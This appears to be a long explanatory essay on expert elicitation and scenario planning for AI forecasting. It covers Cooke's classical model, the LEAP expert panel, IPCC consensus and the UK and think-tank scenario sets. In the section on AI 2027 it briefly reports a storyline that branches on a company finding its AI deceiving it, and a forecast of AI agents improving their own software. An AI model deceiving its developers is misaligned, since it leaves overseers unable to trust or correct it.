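If some experts are better than others, it seems sensible to give the better ones more weight. The best-known alternative to equal weighting is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The experts' results on the seed questions determine how much weight their other answers get. Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and, at the World Health Organization, foodborne illness.

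For each quantity, an expert gives three figures, called the 5, 50 and 95 per cent points, which the expert thinks have a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of being too high. These points divide the possible values into four ranges. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true values should fall into these ranges in the proportions 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent.

The calibration score measures how closely the expert's results match that pattern. If *p* is the expected share of results in a range and *s* is the observed share, the divergence *D* is the sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) over the four ranges, where an empty range adds nothing. With *N* seed questions, the score is the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds 2*ND*.

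In one example, an expert answers ten seed questions and the true values fall 2, 3, 3 and 2 across the four ranges. The two outer ranges each contribute 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) to *D* and the two inner ones each contribute 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45), so *D* is 0.311 and 2*ND* is 6.22. A chi-square variable exceeds 6.22 about 10 per cent of the time, so the expert's score is about 0.10. For an expert with 0, 5, 5 and 0, *D* is ln(0.5/0.45), or 0.105, so 2*ND* is 2.11 and the score is 0.55.

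| True values in each range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It falls steeply as surprises accumulate, and more slowly when an expert is too cautious. A well-calibrated expert could easily have no surprises in ten questions, since the expected number is one. But the same pattern over fifty questions, with counts of 0, 25, 25 and 0, would score only about 0.015, because that expert's ranges are clearly too wide.

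An expert can be well calibrated but of little use if their ranges are very wide, so the information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organiser sets an overall range that covers all the experts' answers with a margin on either side, and measures how far each expert's distribution departs from an even spread across it. The score for one question is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*w*) over the expert's four ranges, where *p* is the probability assigned to each range and *w* is its share of the overall range. If the overall range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76. The organiser averages these scores over the questions.

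An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the expert with no surprises has an information score of 1.15 and the one with four surprises has 1.76, the products are 0.63 and 0.18, so they get 78 and 22 per cent of the weight. Information scores differ between experts by a few-fold at most, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so experts rarely gain weight through false precision.

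Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. Cooke needed the cutoff to make the system a proper scoring rule in the long run, so that experts do best by stating what they believe. Organisers usually try every possible cutoff and keep the one whose weighted combination scores best when treated as another expert. This can leave one or two people with all the weight, which is awkward to explain to the other experts and the panel's funders.

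Professional credentials are weak evidence of calibration. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015. Of the 320 experts, 227 had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. Yet 25 of the 33 panels had at least one expert with an acceptable score.

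Testing whether weighting improves the final forecasts is harder, because the true values seldom become known in time. Colson and Cooke therefore computed weights from 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination scored about three quarters as high as the equally weighted one on calibration, but was about twice as informative. The product of the two scores was higher for the weighted combination in 26 of the 33 studies. A client who cares mainly about not being surprised could still prefer equal weights for their better calibration.

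In an earlier test, Robert Clemen (2008) left out one seed question at a time and found no consistent advantage for weighting. Cooke replied that this test is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight in the combination used to predict that question. The reply seems right to me, though almost all the data on both sides come from people who practise the method. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe (2015) objected more broadly in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They doubted that anyone can build a test of expertise reliable enough to justify unequal weights, and expected no significant benefit from them.

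Contests between AI forecasting programs are a newer source of evidence, and they cover far more questions than any human panel could answer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of programs with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best programs scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. A team of all 274 programs, counted equally, scored 12.08 points below.

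### Seed questions for a technology that does not exist

Seed questions have to come from the experts' own subject. Cooke and two colleagues found in 1988 that experienced specialists did much better than inexperienced ones inside their field and about the same outside it, and that scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict scores on professional questions. Volcanologists can answer seed questions about past eruptions of the volcano they are assessing, but a technology that does not exist yet has no past record to draw such questions from.

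The obvious substitutes are near-term questions about the technology's forerunners. For advanced AI, these could be next year's scores on a mathematics benchmark, the electricity that data centres use, or the share of working hours in which people use AI. One problem is that the chi-square calculation treats the seed questions as independent, but AI benchmark scores tend to rise together. Suppose progress speeds up and all ten true values land above an expert's 95 per cent points. The expert has arguably made one mistake, about the pace of progress, but their calibration score is less than one in a trillion. Most of the panel would also fail, and the weight would go to whoever had expected the fastest progress, whether or not they had good reasons.

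Skill on near-term questions also may not carry over to distant ones. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included both kinds, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Weighting by short-run accuracy would therefore not have moved the long-run estimates in any particular direction. Nobody can check yet whether the more accurate participants also made better estimates for 2100.

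The link is a little stronger for AI timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks than people who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that a person can expect fast gains and still expect human-level AI to take decades, if they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. It gives Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example. Two people who expect fast gains could score equally well on every benchmark question and still differ by decades on the question a government cares about, because these seed questions would not test the point they disagree on.

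Testing AI forecasters is a quick way to see whether skill on one kind of question transfers to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best of them now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Those systems' skill on ordinary questions did not carry over to conditional ones, though AI forecasters may have improved since.

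Organisers could also ask about the history of other technologies, such as how many years passed between the first public electricity supply and the wiring of half of American homes. That would test whether AI specialists know how wide to make their ranges on an unfamiliar subject but, given the 1988 result, would reveal little about their judgement of AI. Near-term seed questions seem more useful for spotting bad forecasters than good ones. If someone's 90 per cent ranges keep missing on questions resolved within eighteen months, there is little reason to trust their narrow range for 2050, but passing this test shows only that they can forecast eighteen months ahead.

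### Negotiated consensus

Governments more often ask experts to agree on a text. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Scientists write chapters assessing the published evidence. Government delegates and the lead authors then go through the summary for policymakers line by line until the delegates accept each sentence and the authors agree that it matches the chapters. The IPCC's procedures require "best endeavours" to reach consensus. If consensus isn't reached, delegates with differing views must explain them and can ask to have them recorded. The authors are supposed to represent scientific disagreements in the report itself.

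The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty in its reports. Confidence in a finding ranges from very low to very high, depending on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where the authors can give probabilities, "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Without numerical definitions, experts can interpret such words very differently. When M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, asked members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency what "likely" meant for a chemical that might cause cancer, their lowest acceptable probabilities differed by a factor of about ten thousand. Fixed terms solve that problem, but they also make it easier to agree on wording without agreeing on a probability. An author who believes 70 per cent and one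 who believes 95 can both accept "likely", and readers cannot tell whether the two agreed.

The headline figures of a consensus report may omit whatever its contributors cannot agree on. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, excluding any future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to estimate. The report included this caveat, but the range was easier to quote. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that policymakers also need to hear about extreme possibilities that a consensus may play down. Jonathan Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists about the ice sheets, using Cooke's model. The resulting 90 per cent range for total sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions extended beyond two metres, more than twice the upper figure in the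 IPCC's 2013 report.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, borrows some of the IPCC's process but gives governments less control. More than a hundred people contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. An update issued between the two editions, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), lists an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel gives only technical feedback, and neither it nor the report endorses any policy. Governments don't have to approve the text sentence by sentence, as they do at the IPCC, so the writers can describe disagreements instead of negotiating them away.

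The International AI Safety Report describes expert disagreement in prose. The first edition, from January 2025, said that some experts find it implausible that humans will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and some give it a modest probability but think it severe enough to need attention. The second edition treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible up to 2030. These descriptions acknowledge dissent but don't show how many experts hold each view, and the wording would be much the same whether 3 or 50 experts out of 100 dissented.

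### The case for leaving opinions uncombined

*Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (Morgan, 2014) carefully examines when to ask experts for numbers at all. Morgan supports the practice because some decisions cannot wait for the research that would settle them, and because probabilities from well-prepared interviews give a decision-maker far more information than words like "likely". A good interview also prompts experts to review evidence they might otherwise forget, including reasons they could be wrong.

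He insists that elicitation is neither cheap nor a substitute for research, and that it should come only after the available research and analysis. He also warns that on some topics even experts lack the knowledge to support a prediction, and that experts are routinely overconfident. Good interviewing reduces this overconfidence but does not eliminate it.

Morgan is especially wary of combining expert opinions. If experts disagree because they have different theories of how the world works, an average may describe a world that none of them believes in. He would rather run each expert's answers through the policy analysis separately, so that the decision-maker can see whether the disagreement affects the decision. David Keith (1996) pointed out that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. In 2006 Morgan, Keith and Peter Adams published interviews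 with 24 leading scientists about how much airborne particles cool the planet. The experts' uncertainty ranges were often much wider than the one in the IPCC's 2001 summary.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for AI policy in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised. They write that "structured disagreement matters more than consensus." They want to know whether experts disagree over facts, theories or values, because each calls for a different response. More data may settle a dispute about facts, but no forecast can settle one about values. They observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI, so differences in information cannot explain all the disagreement.

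Supporters of pooling reply, reasonably, that a minister must either fund a programme or not, and that someone who reads forty separate forecasts will combine them mentally, probably giving too much weight to the most vivid or most senior. Helmer made the same argument about private forecasts, and the record of group medians against individuals supports it. The two positions are compatible, because an organiser can publish a pooled figure for those who need one alongside the individual answers and the reasons for them.

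### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) aims to collect expert forecasts about AI every month. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Unlike Delphi panelists, LEAP members answer each question once, though the institute asks some questions again about a year later.

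Only about 280 of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part, and most of the other participants came through recommendations. Twenty-eight per cent of the experts who answered had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Only 8 per cent worked at the leading AI companies, compared with 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave extra weight to under-represented groups, as opinion pollsters do, and the main results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can correct only for recorded characteristics.

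Each survey has five or six questions with written resolution criteria. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules. Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Many others ask for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which lets the institute separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Delphi studies usually mix the two. The total variance of the pooled forecast equals the average variance within each expert's forecast plus the variance between the experts' central estimates. The median expert thought that people would use generative AI in 18 per cent of US working hours in 2030. On that question, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53 per cent of the variance and disagreement between them for 47 per cent. The split was almost even across all such questions, so a report that showed only the spread of best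 guesses would miss about half of the variation.

Long-range questions are harder to score, and the institute settles some of them by asking the panel at a later date. One question asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been "rapid", and the institute first presented the average answer as the chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that someone who is sure a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 25 per cent, even if they think "rapid" has no chance of being the majority view. The institute then reworded the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

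The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that beats a strong professional (the 90th percentile) on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065, compared with a date of 2047 for superforecasters.

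That survey was also the first to repeat an earlier question, which asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. Panellists answered on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Because these are the same people, the rise cannot come from a change in who answered, which has been a problem in Delphi studies since 1964.

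The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked for forecasts under both slow and rapid AI progress, which is closer to what a planner needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports median forecasts for US life expectancy in 2100 of 95 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. With rapid progress, the median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 5 per cent a year, up from about 2 per cent now. Experts expected average life satisfaction around the world to change little in either case.

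The panel's early forecasts of AI's abilities have already proved much too slow. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd (2026), who sits on the panel, reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of these problems. Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance of this by the end of 2027. The panel did better on effects outside the laboratory. Most members expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of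 work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. Todd adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

Better pooling would not have corrected the mathematics forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so averaging the four groups had little to cancel out. Weighting by performance would now favour the members who expected the fastest progress in mathematics and coding. The institute plans to examine whether members who do well on short-range questions hold different long-range views. It will have to decide how far a good forecast of a mathematics score qualifies someone to predict when machines will be able to do most office work.

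## Scenario planning: several futures in place of one forecast

A government that had based its plans on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecasts for mathematics would have made the wrong plans. Scenario planners try to reduce this risk by preparing for several futures instead of only the most likely one.

Scenario planning took shape at RAND in the 1950s, where the physicist and strategist Herman Kahn wrote accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and how each side might respond. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so he had no record to extrapolate from, but a story could show officials a decision they had not thought about. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell under Pierre Wack gave managers scenarios in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price rose steeply, while most of the industry was planning for steady growth. When the price roughly quadrupled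 in the winter of 1973–74, Shell's managers had already discussed what they would do. Consultants have retold this story ever since, but it is a single case, remembered because the scenarios turned out well.

### How a team builds scenarios

Suppose a city council must decide whether to build a tram line that would open in 2033 and run for at least thirty years. Some councillors fear that driverless taxis will leave the trams empty.

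The council starts with the decision because that determines which parts of the future it needs to consider. Here it wants to know whether enough people will ride the tram in 2045 to justify the cost.

Its planners then list the driving forces, meaning anything that could raise or lower passenger numbers. The list might include the price of driverless rides, home working, the age of the population and electricity prices. They leave out road tolls because the council sets them, and a scenario should describe what the planner cannot control. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for officials, excludes any action by the UK government for the same reason.

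The planners pick the two remaining forces that are both important and uncertain. Population ageing matters, but they can predict it fairly well, so they include it in every scenario. Electricity prices are uncertain but would affect trams and electric taxis about equally. That leaves the price of driverless rides and the number of people who still travel to the centre for work. Taking a high and a low value for each gives four combinations.

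| | Most office staff travel to the centre | Most office staff work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides cost less than a bus fare | Gridlock: cheap cars fill the roads, and the tram is the fastest way in | Door to door: people take cheap cars between suburbs, and the tram runs almost empty |
| Driverless rides cost more than a bus fare | Rush hour: buses and trams are full | Quiet streets: a few buses are enough |

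For each combination, the planners write a one- or two-page narrative explaining how the city got there. In "Gridlock", cheap rides draw people off the buses in the early 2030s, empty cars circle between customers, traffic slows to walking pace, and commuters turn to the tram because it has its own track. Writing the narratives shows the councillors, who were worried about driverless taxis, that they should worry more about commuting, because the tram fills up in both futures with a busy centre and fails in the other two.

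The planners finish by choosing warning signs that the council can observe years before 2045 and that would point towards one scenario or another, such as passenger counts on weekday mornings. The council should fix a threshold in advance, for example by agreeing to postpone the tracks if the count stays below 80 per cent of today's level for two years. Otherwise councillors on both sides will read the same counts as proof that they were right.

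Sarma and colleagues want governments to set such triggers for advanced AI. They suggest revising any plan that depends on slow progress once AI systems can finish several-week software projects on their own, or once AI does more than half of AI research.

The result depends heavily on which two forces the planners choose. A council that did this exercise in 2015 would probably have treated office commuting as stable, so none of its four scenarios would have included the home working that followed the pandemic.

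### Whether to attach probabilities

A forecast comes with a probability, but most scenario writers refuse to give one. The Government Office for Science treats the likelihood of its scenarios as outside the scope of its work, and argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot remove deep uncertainty. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, also gives no probabilities. The Centre considered likelihoods but preferred that policymakers think about each possibility rather than about which was the most probable. Sarma and colleagues compare this approach with military planning. Defence planners may disagree about the probability of a war over Taiwan, but they prepare for one because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave.

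Convergence Analysis, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues that someone has to judge which scenarios are likelier, because a typical strategy will succeed in some and fail in others. The tram is worth building in the two futures with a busy centre, but the four futures may not be equally likely. If those two have a combined probability of 90 per cent, the council should probably build the line, and if they have 20 per cent it should not. Even the military planner uses a rough probability when deciding that a war over Taiwan is plausible enough to prepare for and an invasion from Mars is not.

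Scenario writers who decline to give numbers tend to express likelihoods in words. The Centre for Future Generations lists "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" among its main takeaways. The Government Office for Science expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated. Readers have to guess what probabilities "unlikely" and "expect" stand for, a problem the IPCC tried to solve with its fixed vocabulary.

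Much of the dispute goes away if forecasters assign the probability to the combination and not to the story. The four boxes in the council's table cover every possibility and do not overlap, so their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. In 2045 anyone will be able to see which box the city is in. The story about empty cars circling in the 2030s is one of many ways to reach its box. The Government Office for Science could not do this for its five scenarios, because it says the real future will mix elements of them and may move from one to another. It could assign probabilities to the three paths for AI's abilities behind the scenarios, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or sharply accelerated.

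### What a detailed story does to judgement

Writing a scenario as a story also makes its probability harder to judge. Suppose that "Gridlock" needs five things to happen, each with an 80 per cent chance. If they are independent, the whole story has a 33 per cent chance, and with ten such steps it would have 11 per cent. Steps in a good narrative usually depend on each other, which can make the whole story more likely. If the first step has an 80 per cent chance and each later step has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the five-step story has a 65 per cent chance. But a story can't be more probable than its least probable step, and adding a detail can never make it more probable.

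People often judge a more detailed scenario to be more likely, because each added step seems to explain the next. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, although an invasion followed by a suspension can't be more likely than a suspension alone.

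Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts and described the work in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked them to imagine many ways in which Canada might break up and many paths the Japanese economy might take. *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent. The experts had also raised their estimates for things that did not happen, so their accuracy fell.

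Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total to 100 per cent but would not correct the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with a 60 per cent chance that Canada stays together and a 40 per cent chance that it breaks up. After imagining four kinds of break-up, the expert gives each of them 25 per cent and still gives unity 58, which makes 158. Rescaling turns unity into 37 per cent and break-up into 63, so the expert now thinks the country will probably break up, despite having learned nothing new about it.

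Tetlock classed his experts as "hedgehogs", who explain most things by one big idea, or "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but scenarios misled them more. In a review of Tetlock's book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for non-specialists, larger for stories about change than for stories about continuity, and grew as scenarios became more detailed. When Tetlock pointed out that their estimates did not add up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards those they had formed during the exercise. These findings matter for foresight exercises because organisers often look for open-minded specialists and ask them for vivid stories about change. However, LeCompte describes the evidence on accuracy as limited, and it covers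 only two countries' futures.

Scenarios did better in a larger experiment. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,593 people to different kinds of preparation before a year of forecasting world events. Some had no training. Others spent about 45 minutes learning either to work with scenarios or to reason about probability, for instance by looking for a reference class and averaging several estimates. In each group, some people worked alone, some could see the range of other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

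Mellers and colleagues used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). They added up the squared gaps for all the possible answers to a question, so scores run from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who says 50 per cent to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table gives the average scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question.

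| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the year, people with scenario training scored better than people with no training, and people with probability training scored better still. Both differences were statistically significant. Scenario training helped mostly at the start. In the middle two weeks of a question, people with scenario training who worked alone or in teams scored the same as people with no training.

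This does not contradict Tetlock, who was one of the experimenters. The scenario course warned against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent, so it taught people to avoid the errors he had found. The questions stayed open for only 102 days on average. The experiment suggests that people can learn to use scenarios without making these errors, at least over a few months.

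Scenario planners could fairly answer that they aim to improve decisions, not probabilities. The evidence on decisions is thin but mostly favourable. Phadnis (2017) found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of them with students. Two measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the third, which involved 252 graduate management students. Scenarios reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. They also led to better decisions than ordinary planning tools did, though by the students' own rating.

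*How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes workshops in which executives were as confident after the scenarios as before, but often switched to more flexible and longer-term options. *Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a laboratory game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who had analysed several scenarios were more willing to change. Neither study shows that the new choices turned out better in real organisations. Phadnis also mentions a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster, but this may be because companies that are already doing well can more easily afford planners.

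Tetlock measured probabilities and the later experimenters mostly measured choices, so both sets of results can be right. An organiser who needs both probabilities and plans could ask for the probabilities before anyone reads or writes a story, check that they add up to 100 per cent, and introduce the stories only when the group starts planning.

### Scenarios of advanced AI

The best-known recent scenario about AI, *AI 2027*, has a single main storyline. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company from mid-2025, at times month by month. In March 2027 the company's AI becomes better at programming than the best humans, the company uses it to speed up its research, and by the end of the year its AI far exceeds human ability in general. The story then splits, depending on whether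 the company slows down after finding evidence that its AI is deceiving it. Kokotajlo had written a similar single-path account, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021.

The writers worked forward one period at a time, asking what would happen next, then discarded the draft and started again. They wrote the more hopeful ending last. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of companies and governments, and published separate forecasts to support the main assumptions. In one of these forecasts, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the leading company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 a year.

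Because the scenario is laid out in steps, critics can say which one they reject, which is hard to do with a vague warning. Many steps also have dates, so anyone can check the growth in computing power, or whether AI has overtaken the best programmers by March 2027. But one wrong date would not refute the argument that AI research could speed itself up, nor would a correct date confirm the later steps. The path as a whole is very unlikely, as any story with so many steps must be. It also roughly follows what its authors then considered the most likely year. That year is usually earlier than the one by which they thought success had an even chance, because a project can overrun by decades but can only finish a few years early. They have since changed their dates more than once. Readers who remember only the title may miss these distinctions, and Tetlock's evidence suggests that scenarios this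 detailed inflate probability estimates the most.

A government comparing plans needs to consider several futures, and the number of possible futures grows very quickly with each added uncertainty. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues identified 14 uncertainties about advanced AI, with 47 possible values in total, which allow 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used software to reduce these to four scenarios. Convergence Analysis notes that the scenarios can predict the future only as well as the experts can. Treating each uncertainty separately would be simpler but can mislead. For example, later arrival of AGI may seem safer, but if AGI turns out to be easy to make safe, people might prefer to have it sooner.

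Most teams use judgement to cut the list of possible scenarios. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which made 32 combinations. Its team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 edition adds a sixth uncertainty, job losses, which the office had previously counted as part of how widely people use AI.

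The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine that did not follow from one another. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations, then discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts. The Centre published five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each with two endings. They differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates.

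Ruling out any pair of answers removes a quarter of the 512 combinations. The team ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research because it assumed that governments would make AI a national security priority only if AI research were automated. Someone who disagrees with that assumption has reason to distrust the whole set. The team also left out futures with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse because misuse seemed more relevant to policy, though the team did not think such futures unlikely. Readers therefore cannot tell from the share of scenarios with misuse how probable misuse is.

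The storylines contain dates, so events can contradict them. Plateau was right that coding agents would be routine in software teams by mid-2026, but wrong that progress in AI would level off by late 2026 for lack of data and investment. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software task AI could complete in about half of attempts rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A planner can now drop Plateau as written, though progress could still stall later. Both sets of scenarios reach only to about 2030, so neither is a long-range exercise. The Government Office for Science adds a few points on 2040 to each scenario and warns that outcomes are far more uncertain by then.

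Ross Gruetzemacher has worked on a form of scenario planning that suits longer horizons better. In Gruetzemacher (2020), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and in an earlier article, *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, he proposed maps of many future technologies, with arrows from each technology to those it could lead to. The article compares four ways of making them. Scenario network mapping handles 30 to 50 items but takes 15 to 20 experts and a lot of time. Gruetzemacher's own version, judgmental distillation mapping, covers 6 to 30 items and adds probabilities. If a technology arrives before another that the map treats as a necessary step towards it, that part of the map is wrong, and researchers may find out many years before the last technology on the map is due. They cannot use the map to anticipate a route that nobody drew. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020),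 a research agenda, noted that little work of this kind was public.

In spring 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, combined scenarios with probability estimates. They wrote four scenarios for 2030, based on how fast AI takes off and whether companies and countries cooperate. Over two days, about 20 specialists and professional forecasters looked for developments that would make each scenario more likely, turned the most important into forecasting questions, and estimated probabilities. Usually only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as authoritative.

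The participants gave a 45 per cent chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, then the leading model, by 2027, which happened well before then. They gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. They also gave a 15 per cent chance that the United States would limit computing power by 2027, which it has not done so far. Three questions are too few to judge the participants' skill, but nobody could score the narratives this way.

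Some of the workshop's most useful-looking forecasts are harder to check. Participants put the chance that AI agents would improve their own software at 90 per cent if the government did not restrict models' access to their own programming interfaces, and at 67 per cent if it did. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like these because a government can use them to see what its choice might change. But the government will either impose the restriction or not, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked against what happens, and nobody will observe the 23-point difference.

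### Whether a scenario can be wrong

Sceptics object that scenarios without probabilities or dates cannot be wrong, so their writers cannot learn from them and readers cannot tell good ones from bad. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will include elements from all its scenarios, and it is hard to think of a future that would contradict this.

Defenders reply that scenarios test plans. Dannemand Andersen and colleagues compare them to a wind tunnel, where engineers expose an aircraft to wind and ice to find out what breaks, without claiming that it will meet that weather. In their account, the European Patent Office rated options including automatic patent processing, common patent laws and an open-source patent system against a set of scenarios it published in 2007. Options that relied on decentralised work did badly in a scenario dominated by markets, and options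 that restricted collaboration did badly in one dominated by open science.

The reply is sound but incomplete. Aircraft engineers have records of the weather that aircraft meet, so they can set their wind tunnel to conditions slightly worse than the worst on record. Planners preparing for a technology without precedent have no such records. A plan that works in all four of their scenarios may still fail in a future that none of them covers. The tram council of 2015, for example, could have passed its own test and still built a line for commuters who ended up staying at home.

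Scenario writers can be wrong about the range of futures they offer, even if they don't claim that any one scenario will happen. The Government Office for Science reviewed its 2023 scenarios after three years and decided it had picked the right uncertainties, but it rewrote every scenario. In the new edition, even the lowest level of AI capability for 2030 is substantially above that of 2026 systems. Teams can make such errors easier to find by publishing the combinations they rejected and their reasons, as the Centre for Future Generations did for several of its exclusions. If a rejected combination then occurs, anyone can see which judgement was wrong.

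## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

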